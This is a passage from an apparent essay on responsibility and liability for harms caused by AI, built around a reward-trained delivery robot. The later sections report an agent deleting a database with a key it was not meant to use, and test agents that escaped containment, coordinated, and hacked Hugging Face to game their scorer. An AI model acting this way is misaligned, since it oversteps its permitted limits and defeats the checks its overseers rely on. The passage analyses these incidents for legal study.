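Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, go further and argue that responsibility gaps have a benefit. They ask readers to imagine that two girls, Anna and Dora, have been in a fight and are equally badly hurt. One started it, the other defended herself, and nobody will ever find out which. Anna's parents would still hope that she didn't start it. This suggests that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person even if she never suffers for it. If a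 robot makes the mistakes a human would have made, one fewer person bears that responsibility.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for couriers. A company that pays by the parcel also tempts its human couriers to cut across the cycle lane, and eventually one of them will injure someone and have to live with it. But as Munch and colleagues say, this is only one reason among others, and it applies only where responsibility disappears. In the original case, responsibility moves from a courier on a bicycle to three people in offices.

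### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Blame is only part of what people want after an accident. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can undermine, and argue that the debate since Matthias has mostly concerned blame.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How the robot might undermine it |
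|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | Everyone took care and it still hurt someone |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's actions and reasons to others | The company can't tell the cyclist why it was in her lane |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining their decisions to the public | The city relied on a private contractor's software to approve the routes and can't explain the result |
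| Active responsibility | Seeing one's duty to prevent harm and acting on it | Each engineer thinks safety is a colleague's job |

A single remedy may not solve all of these problems. Insurance could pay the cyclist's medical bills and still leave her without an explanation. A program that explains the robot's route would help with that but wouldn't make any engineer feel responsible for the next design. Active responsibility, unlike the rest, can be missing long before anything goes wrong, and in the delivery case it was probably the first to fail. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that these problems are older than learning machines, since large bureaucracies have long spread decisions over so many people that nobody seems to be at fault.

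Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed the idea of "meaningful human control" to preserve human responsibility as machines become more autonomous. It has two conditions. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people. Under "tracing", it must be possible to follow what the system does back to at least one person who understands both the system and her own moral role in using it.

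The delivery robot fails both conditions. Everyone involved would have agreed that a cyclist's safety matters more than two minutes, but the robot's reward made it respond only to the two minutes. And no one person understood both how it learned and where it was driving. A human with a stop button wouldn't necessarily have helped, because someone watching 50 robots has very little control. A robot that no one watches could still satisfy tracking if its designers had built the right limits into it.

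Baum and colleagues are less optimistic about fully autonomous systems. They think that a human often has to make the final decision, and that she can be responsible for it only if the system gives her its reasons. She couldn't approve every turn of a wheel, but she could approve each new shortcut before the robot adopts it. She would be responsible for that decision if the robot told her that the shortcut saves two minutes by crossing a cycle lane, but not if it told her only about the time saved.

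### Whom people blame

Psychologists have studied whom people blame. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American volunteers read that an AI system hacked into bank accounts to make money for its user. Each person read one of three versions and rated the blame of the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. Each group had 52 to 56 people.

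| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People's judgments depended on who chose the means, and whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no difference. This is troubling for the delivery case, because RL divides the work the same way as the middle row, so people may be most ready to excuse the humans when the method works as intended. However, the user in the story made an innocent request and didn't train the system. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, people judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm and lowered their ratings of the user's part, but not of the AI's. When the human and the AI swapped roles, people judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even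 for the same action.

Earlier results also vary with the situation. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and a machine share control of a car and both make mistakes, people blame the machine less than the human. In a study by Franklin and colleagues, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

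Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, report these earlier findings and add an experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents, such as a data loss or a harmful weight-loss plan, and divided the fault in percentages between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of these jurors, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The experimenters then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Jurors moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

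Part of such a shift can be arithmetic. A juror who gives the AI 30%, the deployer 40%, the user 20% and the victim 10% has to redistribute the AI's 30%. If she keeps the other shares in proportion, the victim's share rises from 10% to about 14%, even though her opinion of the victim hasn't changed. A larger increase is harder to defend, because the new information was about the AI's legal status, not the victim's conduct. Jurors also have to treat fault as a fixed quantity, because the percentages must total 100. On Carro and Lagnado's separate scales, the average blame ratings in the middle version add up to more than 120.

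Findings like these can help predict what juries and voters will do and expose inconsistencies that people would want to correct, but they can't settle who is responsible. A rating of 73.7 for the AI may mean that people think it deserves resentment, or only that the fault lay in the AI, as a driver might blame her brakes. Readers of the stories also learn what each party decided, which the parties to a real accident often dispute. Those who think that responsibility is a status people attribute to one another, as Timaite and Castelle think agency is, will give the ratings more weight. But even they would need to know whether the raters would keep their answers after learning that the head of operations had two weeks of route records and never opened them.

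## Who pays for the harm under civil law

The cyclist with the broken wrist has medical bills and lost wages, whether or not anyone deserves blame for the robot's shortcut. Civil law determines who bears these losses. Being liable means being legally bound to compensate someone or face punishment, and in civil cases it mostly means paying damages. Liability doesn't always follow blame. English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, so a learner who injures someone has to pay even if she tried her hardest. A company that recklessly tests robots among cyclists deserves blame even if nobody is hurt, but in that case it owes no damages.

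The cyclist could try four kinds of claim. The details vary between countries and between US states, but the outlines are similar.

| Claim | What she must prove | Why learned behaviour makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of injury | Nobody chose the shortcut, so she has to find a careless decision behind it |
| Product liability | The robot was defective and the defect injured her | The robot did what its training rewarded, and it has changed since the sale |
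| Strict liability for dangerous animals or activities | The robot belongs in such a category and injured her | Courts have no settled category for learning machines |
| Employer's liability | An employee wronged her in the course of the job | The robot isn't an employee |

### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the cyclist has to show that the courier company or the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. The duty is the easy part, since anyone who sends machines into traffic owes some care to the people in it. To decide what care is reasonable, the American judge Learned Hand suggested in a 1947 case about a runaway barge that courts compare the burden of a precaution ($B$) with the probability of the harm ($P$) times the size of the loss ($L$). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

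$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose each parcel earns the company €2 and a broken wrist costs €10,000. Keeping the robot out of the cycle lane cuts deliveries from 6 parcels an hour to 5, which costs €2 an hour. At the earlier risk of 1 in 10,000 per crossing, the injuries this prevents would cost on average $6 \times 1/10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = $ €6 an hour, so letting the robot cross was careless.

The same calculation applies to the reward designer. A loss of €10,000 is worth 5,000 parcels, well above the penalty of 1,667 at which the long way becomes more rewarding. If she had set the penalty for an injury to match its true cost, and the robot had encountered cyclists in training, it would probably have learned to take the care that Hand's test requires.

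The company will reply that it couldn't have foreseen this particular shortcut, but that is a weak defence because courts generally ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable. In a British case from 1963, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns are an obvious danger of paraffin lamps, and the boy won. A collision is likewise an obvious danger of a robot that hurries through traffic. By contrast, if careful tests among dogs gave no hint of trouble with the robot that hums to scare them out of its way, the pedestrian whose dog bolts will probably lose her negligence claim and bear the loss herself.

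Causation is easier to prove against the courier company than against the developer. The cyclist can point to the route records that the head of operations never read, without explaining the robot's policy. To prove causation against the developer, she has to show that different training would have produced a robot that behaved differently. The robot also kept learning after the accident, so the policy it was using when it hit her no longer exists unless somebody saved a copy.

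In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. Under negligence law, the victim pays for harm that occurs despite reasonable care. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many such cases there are.

### Whether a reward function can be a defective design

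Product liability concerns the condition of the product more than the conduct of its maker. American law recognises three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck; design defects, which every item shares; and inadequate warnings. Lawyers have long disputed whether software is a product. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, courts have begun to treat some of it as one. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the court let a claim go ahead because a chatbot app could be a product with a defective design.

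The robot's shortcut doesn't look like a manufacturing defect, because the developer designed the robot to adapt to local streets, and it learned as intended. One could argue that a robot departs from its design when it picks up a dangerous habit that others of the same model don't, but that design allows robots in different cities to learn different habits.

A design defect fits better. Under the usual American test, the cyclist must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product isn't reasonably safe without it. The reward function looks like a good candidate, since the developer chose it before the sale, installed it in every robot and could have chosen another. An expert can also test an alternative unusually directly, by changing the reward, retraining the robot and counting how often it enters the cycle lane.

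The experiment also shows how the cyclist could lose if her lawyer argues only that the reward should have included a penalty for collisions. Since the simulator had no cyclists, a robot retrained there with the penalty would probably still learn the shortcut and take it on real streets. A rule that keeps the robot on the pavement except at marked crossings would have prevented the injury, so the lawyer should base the claim on the lack of such a rule. A badly chosen reward function can be a design defect, but a claimant still has to connect it to the behaviour that hurt her. As CoinRun showed, a well-chosen reward function doesn't prove that the design was safe.

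The developer can also argue that the robot was harmless when it left the factory and learned its bad habit three weeks later. The best reply is that the robot was prone to learning such habits from the start. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill now before the US Senate that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would support this reply. It defines "design" to include the choice of training data, training, testing and fine-tuning, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that result from the usual development process. Choosing a reward function is plainly part of training. But the definition begins with the product's "intended or known" characteristics, and a developer's lawyers could use that wording against this reply.

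### An employer without an employee

If a human courier had cut across the lane to save time and hit the cyclist, her employer would be liable even if it had hired, trained and supervised her with care. This rule, called vicarious liability, covers wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, including many careless shortcuts, but generally not those they commit on their own errands. The robot's shortcut would fall well within the rule, since it was a way to deliver parcels faster.

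But vicarious liability needs an employee who has done wrong, and the robot is not a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold legal rights or duties in its own name. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that courts generally can't judge whether an action was lawful unless the actor has some recognised legal status, and that AI systems have none. The cyclist can still hold the company vicariously liable for its head of operations, an employee who carelessly failed to read the records.

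US agency law excludes programs for a similar reason. A legal agent has to agree to act for the principal and then owes the principal duties such as loyalty, but a program can't agree in the required sense or owe duties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, still allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract without human review, but the parties are the people or companies using the software.

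In *AI and Liability*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) would prefer the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company has to honour contracts that its human agents sign in its name, and he argues that it shouldn't escape that duty by using software instead. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also find agency law useful for analysing AI agents, particularly its rules on the scope of an agent's authority and on delegation to subagents. However, those rules can protect the principal. A company can sometimes refuse a deal because its human agent exceeded her authority and the other side had no reason to believe she was authorised to make it. The company is less able to make this argument about a tool, so calling software an agent might sometimes help the company more than its customers.

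### Risky agents without intentions

Some legal rules are also hard to apply to AI because they depend on what a person knew or intended. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that whoever published the falsehood knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a language model invents the story, there may be no one who knew it was false. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that such rules could in effect give people who use AI immunity from liability.

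Ayres and Balkin's solution is to use objective standards, which don't require proof of a mental state. These standards either compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do or impose liability regardless of care. Ayres and Balkin stress that the standards apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs, and that the programs themselves are not the responsible actors. In the defamation example, a court would ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to stop its model from inventing crimes, such as checking accusations against the sources it cites.

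An advantage of this approach is that a civil court doesn't have to decide whether a trained policy has goals or acts for reasons. If the planner in the take-or-wait problem does act for a reason, Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI systems lack intentions "in the way that humans do" may need some qualification, but their standards would work just as well. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) goes further and proposes letting courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, also without making the system a legal person.

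Objective standards leave open whether to judge a robot's single act or the company's decision to use robots. Suppose the robots injure half as many people per parcel as human couriers do, but one of them drives into a glass door that no human would have missed. In that act, the robot did worse than a reasonable courier, but the company may well have been reasonable to use such robots. Ayres and Balkin's emphasis on the people behind the program supports judging the company's decision, which favors developers over the person injured behind the door.

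### Strict liability and its costs

Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm even if they were careful and didn't intend it. The common law already applies it to wild animals and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Running a pavement robot probably doesn't count as abnormally dangerous, because a careful company can make the robot reasonably safe. The keeper of an ordinary dog traditionally became strictly liable once she knew it was dangerous. The courier company's robot had a record of crossing the lane, so a similar rule could make the company strictly liable if it knew about that record. But a rule that depends on actual knowledge gives companies a reason not to read their records.

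*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme based on the comparison with dogs, by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They classify AI systems by how risky they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. New York City's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, is a Pomeranian. Self-driving cars are pit bulls, an open model that thousands of developers have modified is a fox, and dangerous agents beyond anyone's control are wolves. The delivery robot would presumably belong with the self-driving cars, though as a smaller risk. Liability works only when there is an owner to sue, so it would not work for the wolves, which medieval England relied on killing.

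The economic case for strict liability is that it makes whoever profits from a risk pay for it. With the earlier figures, and assuming for simplicity that the long way is harmless, one robot earns the following each hour:

| | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from parcels | €12 | €10 |
| Expected cost of injuries | €6 | €0 |
| Profit if cyclists bear the injuries | €12 | €10 |
| Profit if the company bears them | €6 | €10 |

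A company that has to pay for injuries will choose the long way, and no court has to study its engineering. Negligence law would give it the same incentive here, because the carelessness is easy to prove. Negligence law works less well for precautions that outsiders can't easily assess, such as how many rare situations a developer included in training. Strict liability encourages those precautions too, and it also entitles the pedestrian whose dog bolted to compensation.

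Critics object that this will make useful products expensive or keep them off the market. For the delivery robot, the expense looks small. If 50 robots going the long way deliver 2,000 parcels a day and still cause one €10,000 injury a year, paying for it adds about 1.4 cents to each parcel. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose language model, which may cause very large losses in ways an insurer can't price. A small developer might go bankrupt and leave the victims uncompensated. A developer that gives its model away has no sales over which to spread the cost. And if vans injure more people than robots do but van drivers pay only when they are careless, strict liability for robots alone could keep vans on the road that robots would otherwise replace.

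It also matters who is strictly liable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that liability can fall on the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Making only the developer pay would weaken the courier company's incentive to read its route records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to give companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure, on the theory that companies will be more open if they have less to fear from lawsuits. But the cyclist would then receive no damages.

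On balance, the case for strict liability is good where a product injures bystanders, who never agreed to the risk and can't inspect the training. Strict liability needs insurance requirements, because a bankrupt developer can't pay the victims, and it should leave the deployer liable for its own carelessness. The case is weaker for a user who knowingly gave a language model too much access and then lost her own files.

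### The new European rules

The European Union will soon apply something close to this. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Robots already on the streets by then will remain under the 1985 rules.

The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer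 also can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software or updates within its control.

It also makes claims easier to prove. If the cyclist presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as training records, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

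A developer can generally escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge meant nobody could have discovered the defect, though member states may remove this defence. It might succeed for the humming robot, but would hardly succeed for the shortcut, since RL researchers have known for decades that learning systems exploit gaps in their rewards. The directive also covers only injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not the loss of data people use professionally. A company whose language model deletes its business records would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

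EU product liability law applies mainly to manufacturers, so a claim against the courier company for leaving the records unread falls under national negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claimant can now expect similar help throughout the EU when she sues the robot's maker, but the help she gets when she sues its operator depends on the country.

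### What courts have decided

The best-known decision about an AI system's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a Canadian small-claims tribunal. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded damages of about C$650. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is an ordinary negligence case, in which a misleading page on the airline's website would have led to the same result.

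In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. According to Schneier, the court did not accept that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly, and it called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Its reasoning does not depend on how Google trained the model. Schneier estimates that Google publishes 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces a summary. He accepts that most of the errors are harmless, but if the court's reasoning stands, even a tiny fraction of them would mean many lawsuits.

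A court can divide a loss between the parties responsible for it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Florida decided in August 2025 that Tesla was 33% responsible, and the driver 67%, for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was looking for his dropped phone. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Their case did not depend on reinforcement learning. A jury could divide responsibility for harm caused by the delivery robot in the same way, assigning shares to the developer and the courier company and none to the robot.

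### Lawsuits and rules in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits like these to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, also favours existing liability law. But existing law may leave nobody liable. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that this could happen even when an agent does something that would be a crime for a human. If lawsuits are to replace rules, what a victim has to prove to win matters a great deal.

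The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. For such a defect, the developer would be strictly liable even if it had taken "all possible care". But a claimant who alleges a defective design would normally have to prove that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it, which makes the liability less strict. Courts would have to decide where this requirement applies, because it uses the language of strict liability but refers to the clause on careless design.

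The bill makes deployers liable in surprisingly few cases. A deployer would be liable as a developer would be if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request. The courier company used the robot as intended and left the learning switched on, as the developer had arranged, so it would probably be dismissed from the federal case, even though its head of operations had the best chance to prevent the injury. The cyclist could presumably still sue the company for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

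In the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors answer the innovation objection by saying that the bill doesn't tell companies how to build their systems and only holds them accountable for their choices. That is fair but incomplete, because developers also need to know roughly which choices will cost them money. Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* raises another concern, that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law.

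Representative Lori Trahan released a stricter proposal, a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, in October 2026, Targeted News Service reports. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes its aim as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would cover the humming robot, which a negligence claim probably wouldn't. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse.

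Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, thinks talk of rogue agents is misleading. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Ferguson promised in Austin in September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what it had been told.

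But Ferguson had earlier opposed an FTC case against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews, because he thought a provider should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will break the law. When the FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025, it quoted his warning that such cases risk "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle", as Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* recounts. He has also told Congress that the FTC shouldn't be a general regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). His remarks in Austin describe how he intends to enforce the law and don't bind any court.

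His account of the facts doesn't fit every case. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, ran into a problem with its login details. According to Brinsa, the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. This broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. The delivery robot, by contrast, had no rule against the cycle lane and did what its reward encouraged.

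Ferguson is still right that neither system gave itself the power to do damage. Somebody left a key to the live database where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider's system let the agent delete everything without confirmation. If a car rental firm sued over its lost bookings, a court would examine these decisions. PocketOS might cite its written rules as evidence that it took some care, but its lawyers would also have to explain why the agent could find the key.

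## Intent and criminal liability when no human gave the order

A civil court could make PocketOS pay for leaving its access key where an agent could find it, even though nobody there wanted the database deleted. Most serious crimes, however, require a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act, because a conviction condemns someone and can put them in prison. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes illustrated the importance of intent in 1881, when he remarked that even a dog knows the difference between being kicked and being stumbled over.

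Many American criminal codes use four mental states from the Model Penal Code, a template for state laws published in 1962. The last column applies them to the head of operations at the courier company whose delivery robot hit a cyclist.

| Mental state | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | She sends the robot out to hit the cyclist |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | She only wants a fast delivery, but sees that the robot is bound to hit the cyclist |
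| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk | She reads the route records and lets the robot keep crossing the lane |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have | She never opens the records |

In the original story she never opened the records, so she was at most negligent. Criminal negligence usually means a gross departure from ordinary care, and it is enough to convict someone of only a few serious crimes, such as negligent homicide. It is not enough for computer hacking under US federal law, which mattered in the summer of 2026.

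### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in to its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The company didn't yet know which model the system used, and reported the incident to law enforcement.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off to show the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets inside a closed environment. Instead they reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, got into Hugging Face. In a later technical report, OpenAI said it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. It called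 the agents' actions "unintended".

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack without any human telling them to. The agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task and warned that any other way would fail. But many of the tasks were impossible, and they started looking for ways to cheat.

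Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. The agents also gave each other assignments, and one directed hundreds of others, so there were orders of a kind, though none came from a person. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it would help the group. Wijk and colleagues warn that they had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and that these systems made mistakes.

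### Looking for the intent

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, prosecutors must show that the defendant accessed a computer without authorisation and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to the law as it now stands for a charge.

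The OpenAI researchers who launched the test wanted their agents to hack the practice targets, which they had a right to attack. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of the researchers wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face or was practically certain that they would.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports. He said the result would read like an indictment that included a confession. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of her work and at least partly for the company's benefit. If 700 employees had done what the reports describe, prosecutors might have had a case against OpenAI as well as the employees. But the agents are neither employees nor legal persons, so they can't commit the crime that would make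 the company guilty.

Some lawyers think recklessness offers a way round this. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a clause of the hacking law that covers recklessly causing damage. They argue that running a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside could count as reckless. OpenAI's account provides some evidence for this. In May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, others found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

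A jury might well call that reckless, although the repairs count in OpenAI's favour. But the clause applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so recklessness about the access isn't enough. Cohen and colleagues also cite the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that spread through thousands of computers and did far more damage than he expected. A court upheld his conviction. But unlike OpenAI, which built its test environment to contain the agents, Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers.

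It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew enough to be reckless. The company says the leaders of its incident response did not realise how much the agents were communicating. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an American appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew and attribute the total to the bank. The same approach could help a prosecutor prove what OpenAI knew, but it wouldn't prove that the company intended to enter Hugging Face, because no employee seems to have had that intention.

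Surprise becomes a weaker excuse with each new incident. In late July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it didn't know this could happen, and that later cases are at least "knowing". Calling them "knowing" goes a little too far, because a company that knows its agents might break out is aware of a risk, which points to recklessness. Knowledge would require the company to be practically certain that they will.

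The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, has warned of this gap, in which "no one could be liable under current law". The Hugging Face case seems to support his warning for the crime of hacking. The agents came closest to having the required intent but can't legally be defendants, and the company that can be a defendant doesn't appear to have had that intent. Weil's warning is less convincing as a claim about all liability, since Hugging Face could still try to sue for negligence.

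### Hallevy's three models

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy sets out three ways to assign criminal liability when an AI system carries out the prohibited act.

In the first, the system is a tool. Someone who sends a small child into a shop to steal is the thief, because the child is an innocent instrument. Hallevy treats a programmer or user who commits a crime with software the same way. The approach works well for ordinary criminals. A person who tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers has committed a crime even if the agent chooses every step. The approach doesn't work for the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was using the agents to break in.

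The second model covers crimes that are the "natural and probable consequence" of what a person did. Hallevy imagines an autopilot instructed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the program treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. The programmers never intended a killing, but perhaps they should have foreseen it. According to Hallevy, if they were merely careless, they are guilty only of crimes that require no more than negligence. If they set out to commit one crime and the system went on to commit another, they can be guilty of both.

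The second model fits the Hugging Face case best, but it doesn't support a conviction. A break-in was arguably a foreseeable result of giving hacking tasks, some of them impossible, to agents that had already escaped their limits. But the planned test was lawful, so the agents weren't departing from a planned crime. The only remaining basis for liability is negligence, and the hacking law doesn't make it a crime to negligently let software break into a computer.

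Hallevy's third model makes the system itself liable. He argues that there is no good reason to exempt a system that carries out the prohibited act with the mental state the crime requires, and that its guilt would be added to that of any humans involved. He defines these mental states functionally, so knowing something means taking in factual information and processing it. On that reading, the agents' recorded reasoning is evidence against them, because it shows they knew the attack was out of bounds. Someone who thinks intention requires consciousness will disagree, for the reasons given in the discussion of planning.

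Even if a court accepted Hallevy's account of intention, it would still have to decide what to put on trial. About 95% of the agents involved were runs of the same research model. Each run had its own task, memory and messages, so the individual runs seem the closest counterparts to human conspirators. But a large share of them ended together early on 12 July, before anyone at OpenAI had noticed the attack. The model itself, a file of numbers, remained, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it.

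### Whether to punish a machine

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examine the third model at length in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus mainly on cases where no human behind the system has committed a crime, and they take seriously the arguments for punishing the system in those cases.

One argument is deterrence. Software may not fear punishment, but its owner would take more care if a court could order the destruction of something valuable. Another is that by convicting, a court would condemn what happened and show victims that it was a wrong and not just a malfunction. Abbott and Sarch also think that a machine's lack of a guilty mind is a less decisive objection than it looks. The law has some crimes of strict liability, and it already convicts companies, which have no minds apart from those of their staff. A court could perhaps attribute a mental state to a machine in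 a similarly artificial way.

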